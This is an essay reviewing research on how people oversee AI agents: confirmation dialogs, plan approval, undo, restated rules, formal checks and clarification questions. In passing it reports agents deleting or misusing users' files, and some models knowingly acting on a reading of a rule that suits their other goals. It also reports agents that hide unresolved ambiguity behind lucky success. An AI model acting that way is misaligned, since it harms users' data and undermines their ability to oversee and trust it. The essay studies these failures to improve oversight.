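The automated review in this study also had less power than Claude Code's. It flagged every case of overreach but left the decision to participants, who approved 46% of them. Claude Code's classifier blocks an action outright, and the agent then looks for a safer route or asks the user. So even a reviewer that detects every problem may give weak protection if it can only open a dialog.

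### Asking less often and at better moments

An agent that asks about everything will certainly ask about the harmful action, but by then the user may have stopped reading. As a rough estimate from Anthropic's figures, a user has about a 5% chance of stopping a harmful request that comes after 50 others. If the agent instead asked only a few questions, with a 60% chance of including the harmful action, a user who stops 17% of harmful requests would stop about 10% of harmful actions (0.6 × 0.17). This is double the 5% rate but still low. Asking fewer questions helps only if the agent chooses them well and each one gives the user a fair chance of seeing the problem.

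Users sometimes prefer more interruptions to fewer. *When Should Users Check?* (2025) found that 81% of 48 participants preferred confirming an agent's work at intermediate points to confirming it only at the end, and that participants finished tasks 13.5% faster with intermediate confirmation. Catching a mistake halfway saves users from redoing the work that depends on it. These results on speed and preference don't show that people caught dangerous actions more often.

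### Stating the consequences

What a dialog tells the user can make a large difference. In the experiment by Hossain and colleagues, 80 volunteers each decided on 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke a restriction that the user had set. Four groups of 20 saw different dialogs:

| What the dialog showed | Harmful requests approved | Harmless requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
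| A short description | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16 s |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23 s |
| The details, the user's restriction and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 39 s |
| The same facts, with the consequence stated | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33 s |

In the invoice example, the last dialog quoted the user's restriction and listed raw invoice rows as the attachment's source. The user had to decide whether this broke the restriction.

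Most of the improvement came from giving people the facts in any form. Stating the consequence instead of listing events in order lowered harmful approvals by a further 8 points, but with so few people the true effect could be anything from a 20-point reduction to a 4-point increase. When the violation depended on several linked steps, people approved 7 of 30 harmful requests whether they saw the stated consequence or the log. A good statement can also make people overconfident. Hossain and colleagues note that *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) studied an interface that helped people find errors faster but also raised their false confidence.

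The better dialogs, which described consequences, took twice as long to answer as the short descriptions. If one request in 200 is harmful, users must read about 200 dialogs for each harmful request. That takes a little under an hour with short descriptions, at 16 seconds each, and almost two hours with consequences included. Few people would spend that long on email. Half the requests in the experiment were harmful, which probably kept participants alert. Detailed dialogs therefore make most sense for the few actions that could do serious damage.

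The stated consequence also has to be correct. Hossain and colleagues built a monitor that records which files the agent has read and what it has made from them, so the dialog doesn't depend on the agent's own account. In a separate test, the monitor detected 89% of 120 harmful steps. For the example rule, a useful dialog might read: "You asked me to check before deleting anything important. This folder contains a signed lease, and deleting it can't be undone." But the software can write the second sentence only if it has detected the lease. Stating the consequence therefore helps users who would have clicked without reading more than it helps users whose agent has misread "important".

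### Approving plans

A plan lets the user judge many actions together before any of them happens. *Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) had 248 people use an agent for six everyday tasks, such as booking flights and paying by credit card. The agent drew up a step-by-step plan and then carried it out, and the study varied how much people could intervene at each stage. Intervening could repair weak plans and mistakes in execution, but it took a lot of mental effort, and in some tasks people made the plan worse. Plausible plans misled people into trusting the agent when it was wrong, and being involved didn't make their trust match the results.

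So the 39% of plans that Claude Code's users reject doesn't mean that they catch the dangerous ones. A plan to clear out a mailbox might read "1. Find old messages. 2. Keep the important ones. 3. Delete the rest." Most users would approve this, because it repeats their own word without revealing how the agent interprets it. "Keep messages from the last 30 days and anything marked urgent; delete the other 2,140" would give them something to object to. (Approving a restatement of the rule itself is a separate remedy.)

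### Making actions reversible

If the user can undo an action, overlooking it in a dialog matters much less. When software practitioners in *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) gave agents permission, they cared whether they could undo the action, whether it matched what they had wanted, and whether they could work out afterwards what had happened.

*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (Zhong, Liao and colleagues, 2026) examines 290 public reports of agents misusing files. In 80 of them, the user had let the agent act without approval, often to avoid hundreds of confirmation prompts, and in 31 the prompt didn't make clear what the action would do. The paper's alternative is a file system that holds all of an agent's changes in a staging area and leaves the real files untouched until the user reviews and accepts the changes. Agents that could inspect their own changes noticed and undid the damage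 in 8 of 11 tasks with hidden destructive side effects. In the other 3, the user could still reject the changes at the end. On 112 routine tasks, the agents succeeded as often as before and interrupted the user less.

A review at the end is also a confirmation dialog, and users can be tempted to approve a long list of changes just as quickly. But they only have to answer once, and the list shows what the agent has done. For a mailbox, the agent could move everything it wants to delete into a holding folder and show the user one list, with messages from people at the top and newsletters at the bottom. The user could still miss the lease if it came from the letting agency's software, so messages should stay in the folder for some months after the user approves the list.

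An agent can't undo some actions, such as reading a private message or sending an email that someone has opened. Yan suggests a short countdown before reversible actions, during which the user can cancel. A countdown could also delay an outgoing email, but the agent would take silence as consent even if the user was away, so drafts are still safer for important messages.

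## Paraphrase-back

In paraphrase-back, the system restates a rule as it has interpreted it, and the user checks the restatement before the rule takes effect. Unlike a confirmation dialog, which shows one action, the restatement shows the interpretation the system will apply to every action, so the user can correct a mistake before the system acts on it. If an agent restates "Never delete or send anything important without asking me" as "I'll ask before I delete or send urgent mail", the user can object that a lease is important but not urgent. Users may well read such restatements, since Claude Code's users reject plans far more often than single actions.

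Paraphrase-back works only if three conditions hold. First, the agent's restatement must differ wherever the possible readings of the rule differ, or the user will see the same text whichever reading the agent has adopted. Second, the user must notice when the restatement is wrong. Third, the restatement must match what the system later does.

How much an accepted restatement proves depends mostly on how likely the user was to reject a wrong one. Let m be the chance that the agent has misread the rule, and r the chance that the user rejects the restatement if it has. If users accept every correct restatement, the chance that an accepted rule is still misread is

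m(1 − r) / (m(1 − r) + 1 − m)

With m = 30%, this chance is 18% if users reject half of the wrong restatements and 4% if they reject nine in ten. If a wrong restatement is worded so that no user could tell it is wrong, r is zero and the chance stays at 30%.

The user may feel safer in all three cases. Translation software offers a close parallel. People who can't read the target language often check a translation by having the software translate it back. *Backtranslation Feedback Improves User Confidence in MT, Not Quality* (Zouhar, Novák and colleagues, 2021) studied people translating from English into Czech and Estonian. Seeing the text translated back made them more confident in their translations but didn't make the translations better.

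### Four ways to restate the example rule

Suppose the agent takes "important" to mean contracts, bills and urgent mail, and assumes that one approval can cover a whole batch. The user also wanted to protect personal letters, and to answer a separate question about each item. The agent could restate the rule in four ways:

| Form | What the agent might write | What it reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Repeating the words | "I'll never delete or send anything important without asking you." | Neither mistake |
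| Rewording them | "I'll check with you before I remove or send out anything significant." | Neither mistake |
| Listing consequences | "I'll ask before deleting or sending contracts, bills and urgent mail. I'll delete other mail without asking." | The gap for personal letters, if the user thinks of them |
| Showing borderline cases | "A friend's email with a new address: I'd delete it without asking. Three signed contracts: I'd ask once about all three." | Both mistakes |

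When an agent repeats a user's rule word for word, every ambiguity in the rule remains. The agent would repeat the same sentence however it had interpreted the rule, so the user learns only that it received the words.

Rewording a rule may be worse than repeating it, because a new sentence looks like evidence of understanding even when it is just as vague, as when "significant" replaces "important". A rewording helps only if the new words are more definite than the old ones. Suppose a user tells an assistant to ask before deleting or sending anything important. The reply "I'll ask before I delete anything at all, and before I send anything important" would show that the assistant applies "important" only to sending, and a reply that mentioned "urgent mail" would show that it interprets "important" narrowly.

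A list of consequences is more definite, but the user still has to work out what is missing. "Contracts, bills and urgent mail" sounds sensible, but it wouldn't remind the user of a photo from their grandmother. Most people in McCall and colleagues' study couldn't supply a missing smart-home rule when told only that one was missing.

A borderline case does this work for the user. It is a case that two readings treat differently, so the agent can't give its verdict without revealing which of the two it has adopted. If Φ₁ and Φ₂ are the conditions under which each reading allows an action, a case separates them when

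(Φ₁ ∧ ¬Φ₂) ∨ (¬Φ₁ ∧ Φ₂)

is true. An urgent contract fails this test, because under almost any reading the agent would ask about it. An agent that illustrated its understanding with urgent contracts would reassure the user without proving anything.

Well-chosen examples can rule out many readings quickly. *Automating Requirements Formalization* (Mendoza, Mavridou and colleagues, 2026) describes a system for engineers that generates candidate readings of a requirement, then looks for an example that about half of them allow. Accepting or rejecting the example rules out about half the candidates. An older method compared candidates in pairs and could need up to n − 1 examples for n candidates. If the example rule has 64 readings, the older method could need up to 63 examples, while halving needs six. For requirements with more than ten candidates, the system reduced the effort of checking by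 a factor of 2.5 on average compared with earlier methods.

This would be harder for an email agent. The engineers' requirements concern things like sensor limits, which a formula can describe exactly, but nobody can list every reading of "important", and cases can only separate readings that the software has generated. The agent could avoid part of the problem with a trial run on the user's own mailbox, showing what it would have done with last month's messages, with the hardest ones to judge listed first.

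The user's correction may fix only the case they were shown, so the agent should then say how it would judge new cases, such as the grandmother's photo.

### Whether people can find the fault in a rule

In *STL*, Siu, Leahy and Mann (2023) tested how well people check written rules for a robot. STL stands for signal temporal logic, a relative of linear temporal logic that can also express measured quantities and time limits. In a grid game, blue robots had to fetch a flag and bring it home while avoiding red ones. Each of the 62 participants saw 30 sets of rules for the blue team. For each set, they had to decide whether every plan that obeyed the rules would win, whether a plan could obey them and still lose, or whether no plan could obey them. The rules appeared as formulas, decision trees or indented English text. The researchers classed 49 of the participants as unfamiliar with formal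 methods.

Participants chose correctly 45% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They liked the English version best, but did not do significantly better with it. They also approved rules too readily. They were right more often than wrong when the rules were sound, but the reverse was true when the rules allowed the blue team to lose. Their confidence was almost the same either way. Siu and colleagues suspect that people looked for one winning plan and stopped when they found it. Similarly, an email user could think of a contract, see that the restated rule protects it and press "accept".

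A follow-up tested whether people do better if they have to produce examples. Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in a paper also titled *STL*, recruited 55 people, mostly from the general public, and gave each ten sets of rules, with only "valid" and "invalid" as answers. Two groups had to support their answers by drawing routes for the robot, either three winning routes for "valid" or one losing route for "invalid". In one of these groups, software also checked that each route obeyed the rules.

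| Group | Correct answers | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| No routes required | 62% | 20 minutes |
| Routes, without checking | 66% | 36 minutes |
| Routes, with checking | 67% | 40 minutes |

The differences in accuracy were not statistically significant, and all three groups did only moderately better than the 50% expected from guessing. When nobody checked the routes, 34% of them broke the rules they were meant to illustrate. Hurley and colleagues suggest that drawing routes may have fixed people's attention on a few possibilities. They recommend that software find the edge cases and show them to people. One participant found a good way to look for such cases unaided, by imagining that the robot was "suicidal" and trying to get caught. A user could similarly ask how an agent might follow the restated rule exactly and still do something disastrous.

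The tasks in both experiments were harder than checking a restated email rule. The sets of rules contained dozens of symbols, and participants had to consider every possible route to win somebody else's game, whereas people checking a rule about their own email know what they want. The 45% and the follow-up's overall score of 65% are therefore weak evidence of how many wrong restatements a user would catch. The tendency to approve is more likely to carry over, because Siu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they reanalysed data from people trained in logic. Translating a rule into plain English also doesn't guarantee that readers will see what it allows.

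### Showing outcomes instead of rules

*Understanding Trigger-Action Programs Through Novel Visualizations of Program Differences* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2021) provides the best evidence that cases work better than rule text. The researchers gave 107 people six tasks, most of which involved deciding whether a modified set of smart-home rules met a goal. Each person used one of five displays. Two showed the text of the rules, either plain or with the differences between versions highlighted. Two showed only situations in which the versions would behave differently, as flowcharts or as questions about which outcome the person wanted. The fifth listed general properties, such as "the front door will always be locked when Alice is asleep".

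In the paper's running example, both versions lock the front door in most circumstances. But if someone unlocks it while Alice is asleep during the day, only one version locks it again. In the text, the main sign of this difference is that a rule no longer includes the words "AND it is nighttime". The flowchart shows Alice asleep, the door being unlocked and the two results side by side.

With short, simple rules, plain text worked as well as any other display, and on the easiest task it beat the list of properties, which had no properties to show. On all three tasks with long, complicated rules but only two or three versions to compare, people who answered questions about outcomes did significantly better than people who read plain rules. The flowcharts and the properties each helped on two of them. Participants took about the same time with every display.

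They were also about equally confident with every display, although their scores differed. People reading the plain rules thus did not realize they were missing more, and a user who feels sure about a restatement may have read a text in which the problem is hard to see.

The largest task in Zhao and colleagues' study involved seven things that could each be in one of two states, which gives 2⁷ = 128 possible homes. Software could check them all and find every difference, an advantage that the designers of an email agent lack. More than half of the participants also had some technical background. Even so, participants solved an average of only 2.9 of the six tasks.

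A study of translations had a similar result with people judging ordinary prose. Ki, Duh and Carpuat (2025), in *Should I Share this Translation?*, asked 73 English speakers with little or no Spanish whether Spanish translations of COVID-19 guidance were safe to pass on to a neighbour. Half of the 20 translations were not. Participants decided once without help and once with one of four aids:

- highlights on suspected errors
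- a language model's written assessment
- the Spanish translated back into English
- a table of questions about the guidance, with the answer from the original beside the answer from the back-translation

Everything except the highlights improved people's decisions. The table of questions helped most, and participants found it the least demanding. Each question, such as how long to stay at home, covers one fact, and the table shows the two answers side by side, so the reader doesn't have to search through two similar paragraphs. Borderline cases allow a similar comparison for a rule, except that one of the two answers is what the user has in mind.

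As in the robot experiments, Ki and colleagues found that people were better at recognising good translations than bad ones. But Ki's aids did more than raise confidence, unlike the back-translation that Zouhar and colleagues tested. This may be because Ki's participants only had to decide whether a text was good enough, while Zouhar's also had to produce a better one.

### Restating what the software did

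A restatement also has to be in a form that users can edit, so that they can correct it. Liu, Sarkar and colleagues (2023), in *What It Wants Me To Say*, built a spreadsheet assistant that turned a typed request into program code, ran the code and described it in short English steps. The user never saw the code but could edit the steps and run them again. An ordinary program wrote the steps by analysing the code, so they described what the software had done rather than giving a language model's account of it.

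One task was to find out how many Super Bowls New Orleans had won. The assistant sometimes counted the Super Bowls played there instead. Its answer was a plausible number, but the restatement began "select rows where column Host City is New Orleans", and one participant said they immediately saw what had gone wrong.

Liu and colleagues compared this assistant with one that gave general advice on wording requests, with 12 people in each group. Everyone finished all three tasks. The group with restatements took slightly longer, 33 minutes against 28, but the difference was not statistically significant. Restatements did help people recover from errors. People who saw them recognised more often that an answer was partly right, and built on it 19 times, compared with 7 in the other group. They also said the steps helped them trust the results.

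These users could compare the restatement with a column of results that had just appeared, which someone writing a safety rule can't do because a prohibition produces nothing to look at. Fourteen of the 24 users were also at least moderately experienced programmers. When the researchers fed a restatement back into the assistant as a new request, the result matched the original only about 85% of the time. A user who saves an agent's restatement as the new rule therefore can't assume that the agent will interpret it the way it interpreted the old one.

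### Readback and teach-back

When an air traffic controller clears a plane to descend to a certain height, the pilot routinely reads the instruction back, and the controller listens for mistakes. Repetition is the form of restatement that reveals least about an agent, but it suits radio, where the main danger is mishearing a number. It also works because aviation uses fixed phrases instead of ordinary language, and someone who correctly repeats a phrase with one agreed meaning has probably understood it.

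Readback, like an agent's repetition of a rule, fails when a phrase has two meanings. On a foggy runway in Tenerife in 1977, the co-pilot of a KLM jumbo jet read back a route clearance and added that they were "at take-off". The controller took this to mean that the plane was in position and waiting, but it had already started its take-off run. It hit another jumbo jet, and 583 people died. Aviation authorities later restricted the word "take-off" to clearing a plane to take off or cancelling that clearance.

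Doctors and nurses use teach-back, asking patients to explain in their own words how they will take a medicine. A patient who can only repeat "twice daily with food" may still plan to take both tablets at breakfast. A patient who says "So I take one with breakfast and one with dinner" has explained what the instruction means in practice, and a nurse can tell at once that it is right. A good follow-up question would cover a borderline case, such as what the patient will do after missing a dose.

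In both practices, the person who checks the restatement is trained to do so and has a duty to listen and correct errors. The controller knows the fixed phrases, and the nurse knows which misunderstandings are common and dangerous. With an AI agent, the checker is the lay user, who may not know that "delete" might not cover overwriting, has no agreed vocabulary and loses nothing immediately by pressing "accept". A patient who misunderstands often hesitates or leaves something out, but a language model can restate a misreading as fluently as a correct reading. *INVAR-Agri* (2026) describes a pilot study of translation in which users trusted fluent but wrong output more than clumsy output.

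### Correct restatements and different behaviour

A user can approve a perfect restatement of a rule and still get the wrong behaviour. A chat-based agent generates the restatement separately from its later decision about whether to delete a message, and by then its context also includes hundreds of emails and a task to finish. Nothing guarantees that the decision will match the restatement, even if the agent hasn't lost the rule through compaction, as it may have.

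A model may know what the user means and still act on a different interpretation that better suits its other goals, as some models did in the experiments by Choi and colleagues. *DelegationBench* (2026), a test of when agents should ask before acting, refers to a gap between how models judge a situation offline and what they do when making real tool calls in a loop. Some of its original scenarios were ambiguous, and a follow-up experiment with explicit policies did not explain the gap.

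Asking the agent how it would handle borderline cases doesn't remove this problem, because an answer such as "I'd ask you about the lease" is only a prediction. A trial run on a copy of the mailbox is better evidence, because the same model makes the actual decision with the same instructions and tools. It still can't reproduce every condition of a long job.

### Checkable rules behind the restatement

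The more thorough solution is to translate the user's sentence into a formal rule, restate that rule in English and let ordinary software enforce it. The user then checks a description of the rule that will apply. In *Feedback Makes Perfect*, Ye and Yin (2026) built such a system for rules about cars, drones, factory vehicles and smart homes. In one example, a user asks for a projector blind to "remain closed for the next 5 minutes". The model writes a formula with F ("at some point") instead of G ("always"), so the restatement reads "the blind is closed at some point within the next 300 seconds". The user objects, and the next formula is correct.

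People used the system in 280 sessions and accepted a restated rule within ten rounds in 202 of them (72%). Most of the failures came from weak translation models. With the four strongest models, people accepted between 92.5% and 100% of the rules, usually after one correction or none. In one session with a weak model, the restatements kept showing that most of the rule was missing, and the user kept saying so, but the model never added the missing part.

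These figures measure how often people accepted a rule, not whether they were right to. Experts audited 634 accepted rules and found only five wrong, but the audit covered rules accepted by a language model standing in for the user, as in most of Ye and Yin's experiments. A model that compares two sentences carefully every time may catch many more errors than a person in a hurry.

When a user rejects a restatement, a specific correction such as "It has to stay closed the whole time" is much more useful to the system than "No, that's not what I meant." When Ye and Yin replaced specific corrections with a message that the formula was wrong and the model should try again, the best model's accuracy fell from 99.5% to 89.9%, about what it achieved with no feedback.

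The restatement can also be wrong. A model that sees the user's original sentence while writing the restatement may repeat that sentence and hide any errors in the formal rule. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* (2026), which turns written policies for AI agents into checkable rules, guards against this by giving the model only the formal rule and an identifying number. It then compares the model's description with the original requirement.

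Researchers disagree about how reliable such round trips are. In Ye and Yin's tests, checks based on restatements agreed with experts in 398 of 400 cases (99.5%), while models that compared the formula directly with the requirement reached at most 94.4%. But the restatement method combined three models and each direct comparison used one, which may account for some of the difference. *claimcheck* (2026) describes an earlier comparison on mathematical statements that used one model throughout. The round trip did worse in that comparison, scoring 0.65 against 0.85 on a measure that combines precision and recall. The subject matter probably explains much of this, since a theorem is harder to put back into English than a time limit on a blind. *Faithful Autoformalization of Natural Language Assertions* (2026) also warns that a good round trip doesn't always mean the forward translation was correct.

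Automatic checks also can't show whether a rule is what its author wanted. *Formal Policy Enforcement for Agentic Systems* revises its rules until they agree with a language model's judgement of what the written policy requires. If the translator and the judge both misinterpreted "important" as "urgent", every check would pass, and only the user could discover the mistake. No experiment described here had lay people check an agent's restatement of a safety rule they had written, so how often they would discover such a mistake is unknown.

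A formal rule also needs definite terms. In the example rule, software could replace "important" with a condition it can test, then report the rule back to the user as "I'll ask before deleting any message from someone in your address book." The user can easily check this version, may notice that it leaves out the letting agency, and can rely on the software to enforce it.

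## Clarification questions

With a clarification question, the system asks the user to choose between readings of a rule or to fill a gap in it. An agent given the rule "Never delete or send anything important without asking me" might ask, "Should I check with you about each item, or can I ask about several at once?" The question shows the user which part of the rule is unclear, whereas a restatement of the rule leaves the user to find that part. However, the agent can only ask about problems it has noticed.

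### When a question is worth asking

Suppose a rule has two readings, and the more likely one has probability p. Acting on the wrong reading causes a loss L, and asking a question burdens the user with time and annoyance c. The answer misleads the agent with probability e, perhaps because the user misunderstood the question or replied without thinking.

An agent that doesn't ask acts on the likelier reading, with an expected loss of (1 − p)L. An agent that asks has an expected loss of c + eL. Asking is therefore worthwhile if

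(1 − p − e) × L > c

Take p = 0.9, L = 100 and c = 2. If answers mislead the agent 5% of the time, the left side is 5 and the agent should ask. If they mislead it 9% of the time, the left side is 1, so the agent should act without asking, even though it has a one in ten chance of being wrong. The break-even point is 8%.

A wrong reading of a standing rule can do damage many times, while the user answers the question only once. If L rises to 10,000, the agent should ask even when e is 9%. At that scale the user's annoyance hardly matters, and the decision depends mainly on whether the user's answer is more reliable than the agent's guess (e < 1 − p).

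However, the agent has to rely on its own estimate of p. With L at 100 and c at 2, an agent that gives one reading a probability of 99% will never ask, because even perfect answers would reduce its expected loss by only 1. If that reading is wrong, the agent will act on it every time. Adding "If you're not sure, ask" to the rule doesn't help, because the agent is already confident in its reading.

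### Which questions people can answer

Before language models could hold a conversation, robotics researchers studied how people respond to a machine's questions. Cakmak, Chao and Thomaz (2010), in *Designing Interactions for Robot Active Learners*, found that people preferred a robot that asked questions to one that only received lessons, and thought it was easier to teach. But they didn't enjoy constant questions, and they sometimes ignored questions they considered bad.

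*Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) compared three kinds of question. Eighteen people taught a robot called Simon to pour cereal, salt a salad and pour a drink, and Simon asked two questions about each skill.

| What Simon asked | Voted easiest to answer | Voted smartest | Average time to answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Can I pour cereal like this?" (with a demonstration) | 10 of 18 | 3 of 18 | 3.3 s |
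| "Can you show me how to add salt from here?" | 3 of 18 | 2 of 18 | 24.1 s |
| "Can I pour at different heights?" | 5 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 7.2 s |

The differences in ease were not statistically significant, and each kind of question was always paired with the same skill, so the skills may explain some of the differences. People do seem to find general questions like the one about heights natural. In a separate experiment, 12 people learned tasks from videos and could ask whatever they liked; 82% of their questions were about a general aspect of the task, and 81% were yes-or-no questions.

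Yes-or-no questions are quick to answer, but the answer can leave out a condition. Most of Simon's teachers gave a plain yes or no, some because they didn't trust the robot to understand anything longer. One said yes to the robot and then explained in the questionnaire that this was only true for a full box of cereal. Similarly, a user who fully understands the question "Should I ask you about bills?" may still mislead the agent by answering "yes" when they mean only the bills they pay by hand.

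### Asking when more than one option remains

Ren, Dixit and colleagues (2023), in *Robots That Ask For Help*, tackled the problem of the overconfident system. Their method, KnowNo, was for robots that use a language model to plan. If someone tells such a robot to put the bowl in the microwave, and there is a plastic bowl and a metal one on the counter, it should ask which. KnowNo works like this:

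1. The language model proposes four possible next steps, and the program adds a fifth choice, "an option not listed here".
2. The model scores each option by how probable it considers that option to be the right answer.
3. The program discards every option that scores below a threshold.
4. If one option remains, the robot carries it out. If several remain, it asks a person to choose.

The threshold comes from conformal prediction, a statistical method for turning unreliable scores into sets of options with a known error rate. The researchers collected 400 example scenarios with known right answers and recorded the model's score for the right answer in each. To succeed in 85% of new scenarios, they chose a threshold that the right answer had reached in about 85% of the examples, with a small correction for sample size. If the threshold is 0.2 and the model scores the plastic bowl at 0.6 and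 the metal one at 0.3, both options remain, so the robot asks for clarification.

If C is the set of remaining options, y is the right one and ε is the failure rate the user will accept, the method guarantees that

P(y ∈ C) ≥ 1 − ε

This holds even if the model's scores are poor. A model that often gives the right answer a low score gets a lower threshold, so more options remain and the robot asks more often. To reach about the same success rate in tests on kitchen tasks, a robot needed help in 86% of scenarios when planning with GPT-3.5 and 67% when planning with Google's PaLM 2.

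The guarantee is an average over all scenarios. In the 15% where it allows failure, the model may be so confident in a wrong option that it rules out all others, and the robot then acts without asking. Nothing ensures that these failures are harmless. The new scenarios also have to resemble the examples, and a mailbox's messages may stop doing so when its owner changes jobs. The guarantee also assumes that people always answer correctly, so that e is zero, and that the robot perceives its surroundings and carries out its plan without error. In the kitchen trials, the plan was right 87% of the time, but the task succeeded only 76% of the time.

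Labelling the 400 examples took an hour and a half for the simplest tasks. Few lay users would do this for their own mail, and examples from other people would reflect what those people consider "important".

KnowNo's models are long out of date, and researchers have since trained models to decide when to ask. Li, Wu and Meng (2026), in *When and How Should an Agent Clarify?*, found that models given only instructions asked about every request or asked vague questions. They trained a model with one reward for asking only when a request was ambiguous and another for asking questions whose answers made the right solution more likely. Such training could reduce the model's own overconfidence, but it lacks KnowNo's guarantee.

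### Whether agents ask at the right moments

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested agents on 500 real software problems. Each agent received either the full description of a problem or a shortened version without important details. Unless the instructions mentioned questions, the agents almost never asked any. When the instructions said that asking was critical to success, the models behaved very differently from one another:

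| Model | Failed to ask when details were missing | Asked when nothing was missing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% |

Asking questions raised success rates by up to 74% in a version of the test that required it. The Claude Sonnet models searched the code first and asked only about what they couldn't find there, which took about four questions. Qwen asked six and learned hardly any more. Before asking whether a sender matters, an email agent could similarly check, for example, whether the user usually replies to them.

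These models are old, and the "user" was another language model that had the full description. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) found that simulated users are politer and more informative than real ones. 1.0% of GPT-4o's turns were short, compared with 15.3% of people's. *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* (2026) notes that simulated users are also less likely to give up and leave. Tests with simulated users therefore probably overestimate how much an agent would gain by asking a real person.

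Data from real use is more encouraging but less precise. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed about 500,000 sessions with Claude Code. On the most complex tasks, the agent stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as it did on the simplest, and more often than users interrupted it. But only 13% of its stops were to clarify vague or incomplete requests, while 35%, the largest share, were to offer a choice between approaches. Most of the users were programmers, and Anthropic cautions that the agent may not be stopping at the right moments.

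Tests from autumn 2026 suggest that current agents still ask too few questions. *PersonaCUABench* (2026) tests agents that work on a computer for simulated users with different personalities, who often leave requirements unsaid when they want information. On those tasks, only GPT-6 Astra (23.0%) and Claude Opus 5.5 (11.8%) asked a question more than 5% of the time. Of the 609 questions from all models, 24% concerned something the user had left out, while 53% concerned something the user had already said. Agents asked in 78% of cases when users wanted to review an action first, which is close to what the example rule requires, compared with 16% when users told them to act.

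The phone agents tested in *iPrefBench* (2026) phrased their clarification questions well but frequently failed to recognise that they needed to ask one.

An agent's success rate can hide this failure, because the agent may guess correctly. In part of *EgoUseBench* (2026), agents had to choose an item on a website after an ambiguous request. The researchers reviewed the successful attempts and found that in 20 of 23 by the model Terra and 18 of 21 by Gemini, the agent had picked the right item without resolving the ambiguity. A user who saw only the results would conclude that the agent had understood the request.

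In *DelegationBench*, all ten models asked for clarification less often when they carried out a task with tools than when they only judged a proposed action. Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite's rate fell from 47.5% to 4.2%. The two settings differed in several ways, so the cause is unclear. Three of the models decided correctly in at least 97% of cases when they had explicit written rules, which suggests that a clear answer from the user would help if the agent asks for it.

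### Open questions, choices and concrete cases

*Eliciting Human Preferences with Language Models* (Li, Tamkin and colleagues, 2023) compared ways of finding out what people want, with 388 participants. GPT-4 questioned some of them for five minutes, and others wrote a description of their preferences. The topics were which articles they would like to read, when it is acceptable to steal a loaf of bread, and which email addresses a website should accept as valid. GPT-4 then predicted their decisions on new cases.

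Yes-or-no questions led to better predictions than written descriptions on all three topics, although the study was too small to rule out chance for the loaf of bread. Open questions did particularly well for articles. For email addresses, only questions about concrete cases led to significantly better predictions than knowing nothing about the person. Participants tended to find answering questions less demanding than writing a description, especially when the questions were concrete or needed only a yes or no.

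Descriptions did badly partly because people don't always know their own rules. One participant wrote that an email address should end in ".com" or "co.uk", then accepted one ending in ".edu". An open question can produce the same kind of mistake, because people will answer questions they have never thought about. A user who says only work email is important may change their mind when they see a photo from their grandmother.

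Concrete cases can also reveal distinctions that nobody asked about. GPT-4 asked one participant about stealing bread from a large corporation to feed a family. The participant replied that this would be fine, but stealing it to get back at the corporation would not. By contrast, when GPT-4 asked another participant whether they enjoyed reading about technology and science, the participant answered "Sometimes".

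For the example rule, the three forms might look like this:

| Form | What the agent might ask | What the answer may leave out |
|---|---|---|
| Open question | "What makes a message important to you?" | Anything the user doesn't think of |
| Choice | "Should I ask about each item, or about a whole batch?" | Conditions, such as "a batch, unless it's from my landlord" |
| Concrete case | "Should I ask before deleting this email with Anna's new address?" | What to do with the next email |

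A question that offers a set of choices can steer the user away from what it omits, such as personal letters, just as a restatement that lists "contracts, bills and urgent mail" can. Li and colleagues looked for a related effect and found no sign that GPT-4's questions had changed people's later decisions. But their participants could reply in their own words, and a row of buttons gives users less freedom. KnowNo's "an option not listed here" partly helps, though the user still has to think of the missing option.

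Some choices also let the user put off the decision, such as "ask", which participants in *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* usually chose.

For a rule about importance, the agent could sensibly ask one open question, then test the answer with a few concrete cases from the user's own mailbox. These can be the same borderline cases that make a good restatement. The agent can't ask many questions, because people stop reading prompts that keep coming. It should probably start with questions about actions that can't be undone. In *Assistant or Actor?* (2026), a study of students using an AI agent, whether an action could be undone mattered more to the students than how much was at stake.

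### Less checking after answering

Clarification questions can make users less careful. Zheng, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Is That Clear?*, gave 180 people everyday decisions to make with an AI assistant, such as choosing a smart lock. Half of them first answered two questions about their preferences. Each person then received three recommendations, two of which broke a requirement that was still on the screen. For example, if the lock had to be installed within a week, the assistant might ask whether the user wanted to install it themselves, then recommend a lock that suited their answer but took two weeks to arrive.

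| | No questions | Two questions first |
|---|---|---|
| Average time reviewing a recommendation | 81 s | 55 s |
| Correct recommendations accepted unchanged | 61% | 76% |
| Faulty recommendations accepted unchanged | 39% | 52% |

People who had answered questions were more satisfied and felt better understood, but they did not trust the assistant more in general. They were most likely to miss a fault when it concerned a topic they had answered a question about. They accepted 60% of recommendations with such a fault and 43% of those with a fault elsewhere.

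Part of the higher acceptance is reasonable, because the assistant used people's answers to give them recommendations they liked better. Without questions, it chose between their possible preferences at random. But matching a buyer's preferences doesn't fix a fault such as a lock arriving a week late. People who asked for changes could also have been objecting to something other than the fault, so how often they named the fault is a better measure. They named it for 23% of the faulty recommendations when they had answered a question on that topic and 37% when they hadn't. The difference in naming faults between the group with questions and the group without (30% against 38%) could be due to chance.

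The decision rule above leaves this effect out. Suppose there is a 20% chance that the agent has also made another mistake, which would cause a loss of 100, and that asking a question makes the user 13 percentage points more likely to let that mistake through. Asking then adds an expected loss of 0.2 × 0.13 × 100 = 2.6. In the first example, asking reduced the expected loss by 5 at a cost of 2, so this effect lowers the net gain from 3 to 0.4.

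These figures are a rough illustration, since Zheng and colleagues studied recommendations, not rules. A user who has just told an agent how to handle personal letters may also feel that the letters are taken care of, and be less inclined to look for them in the trash.

### How far one answer extends

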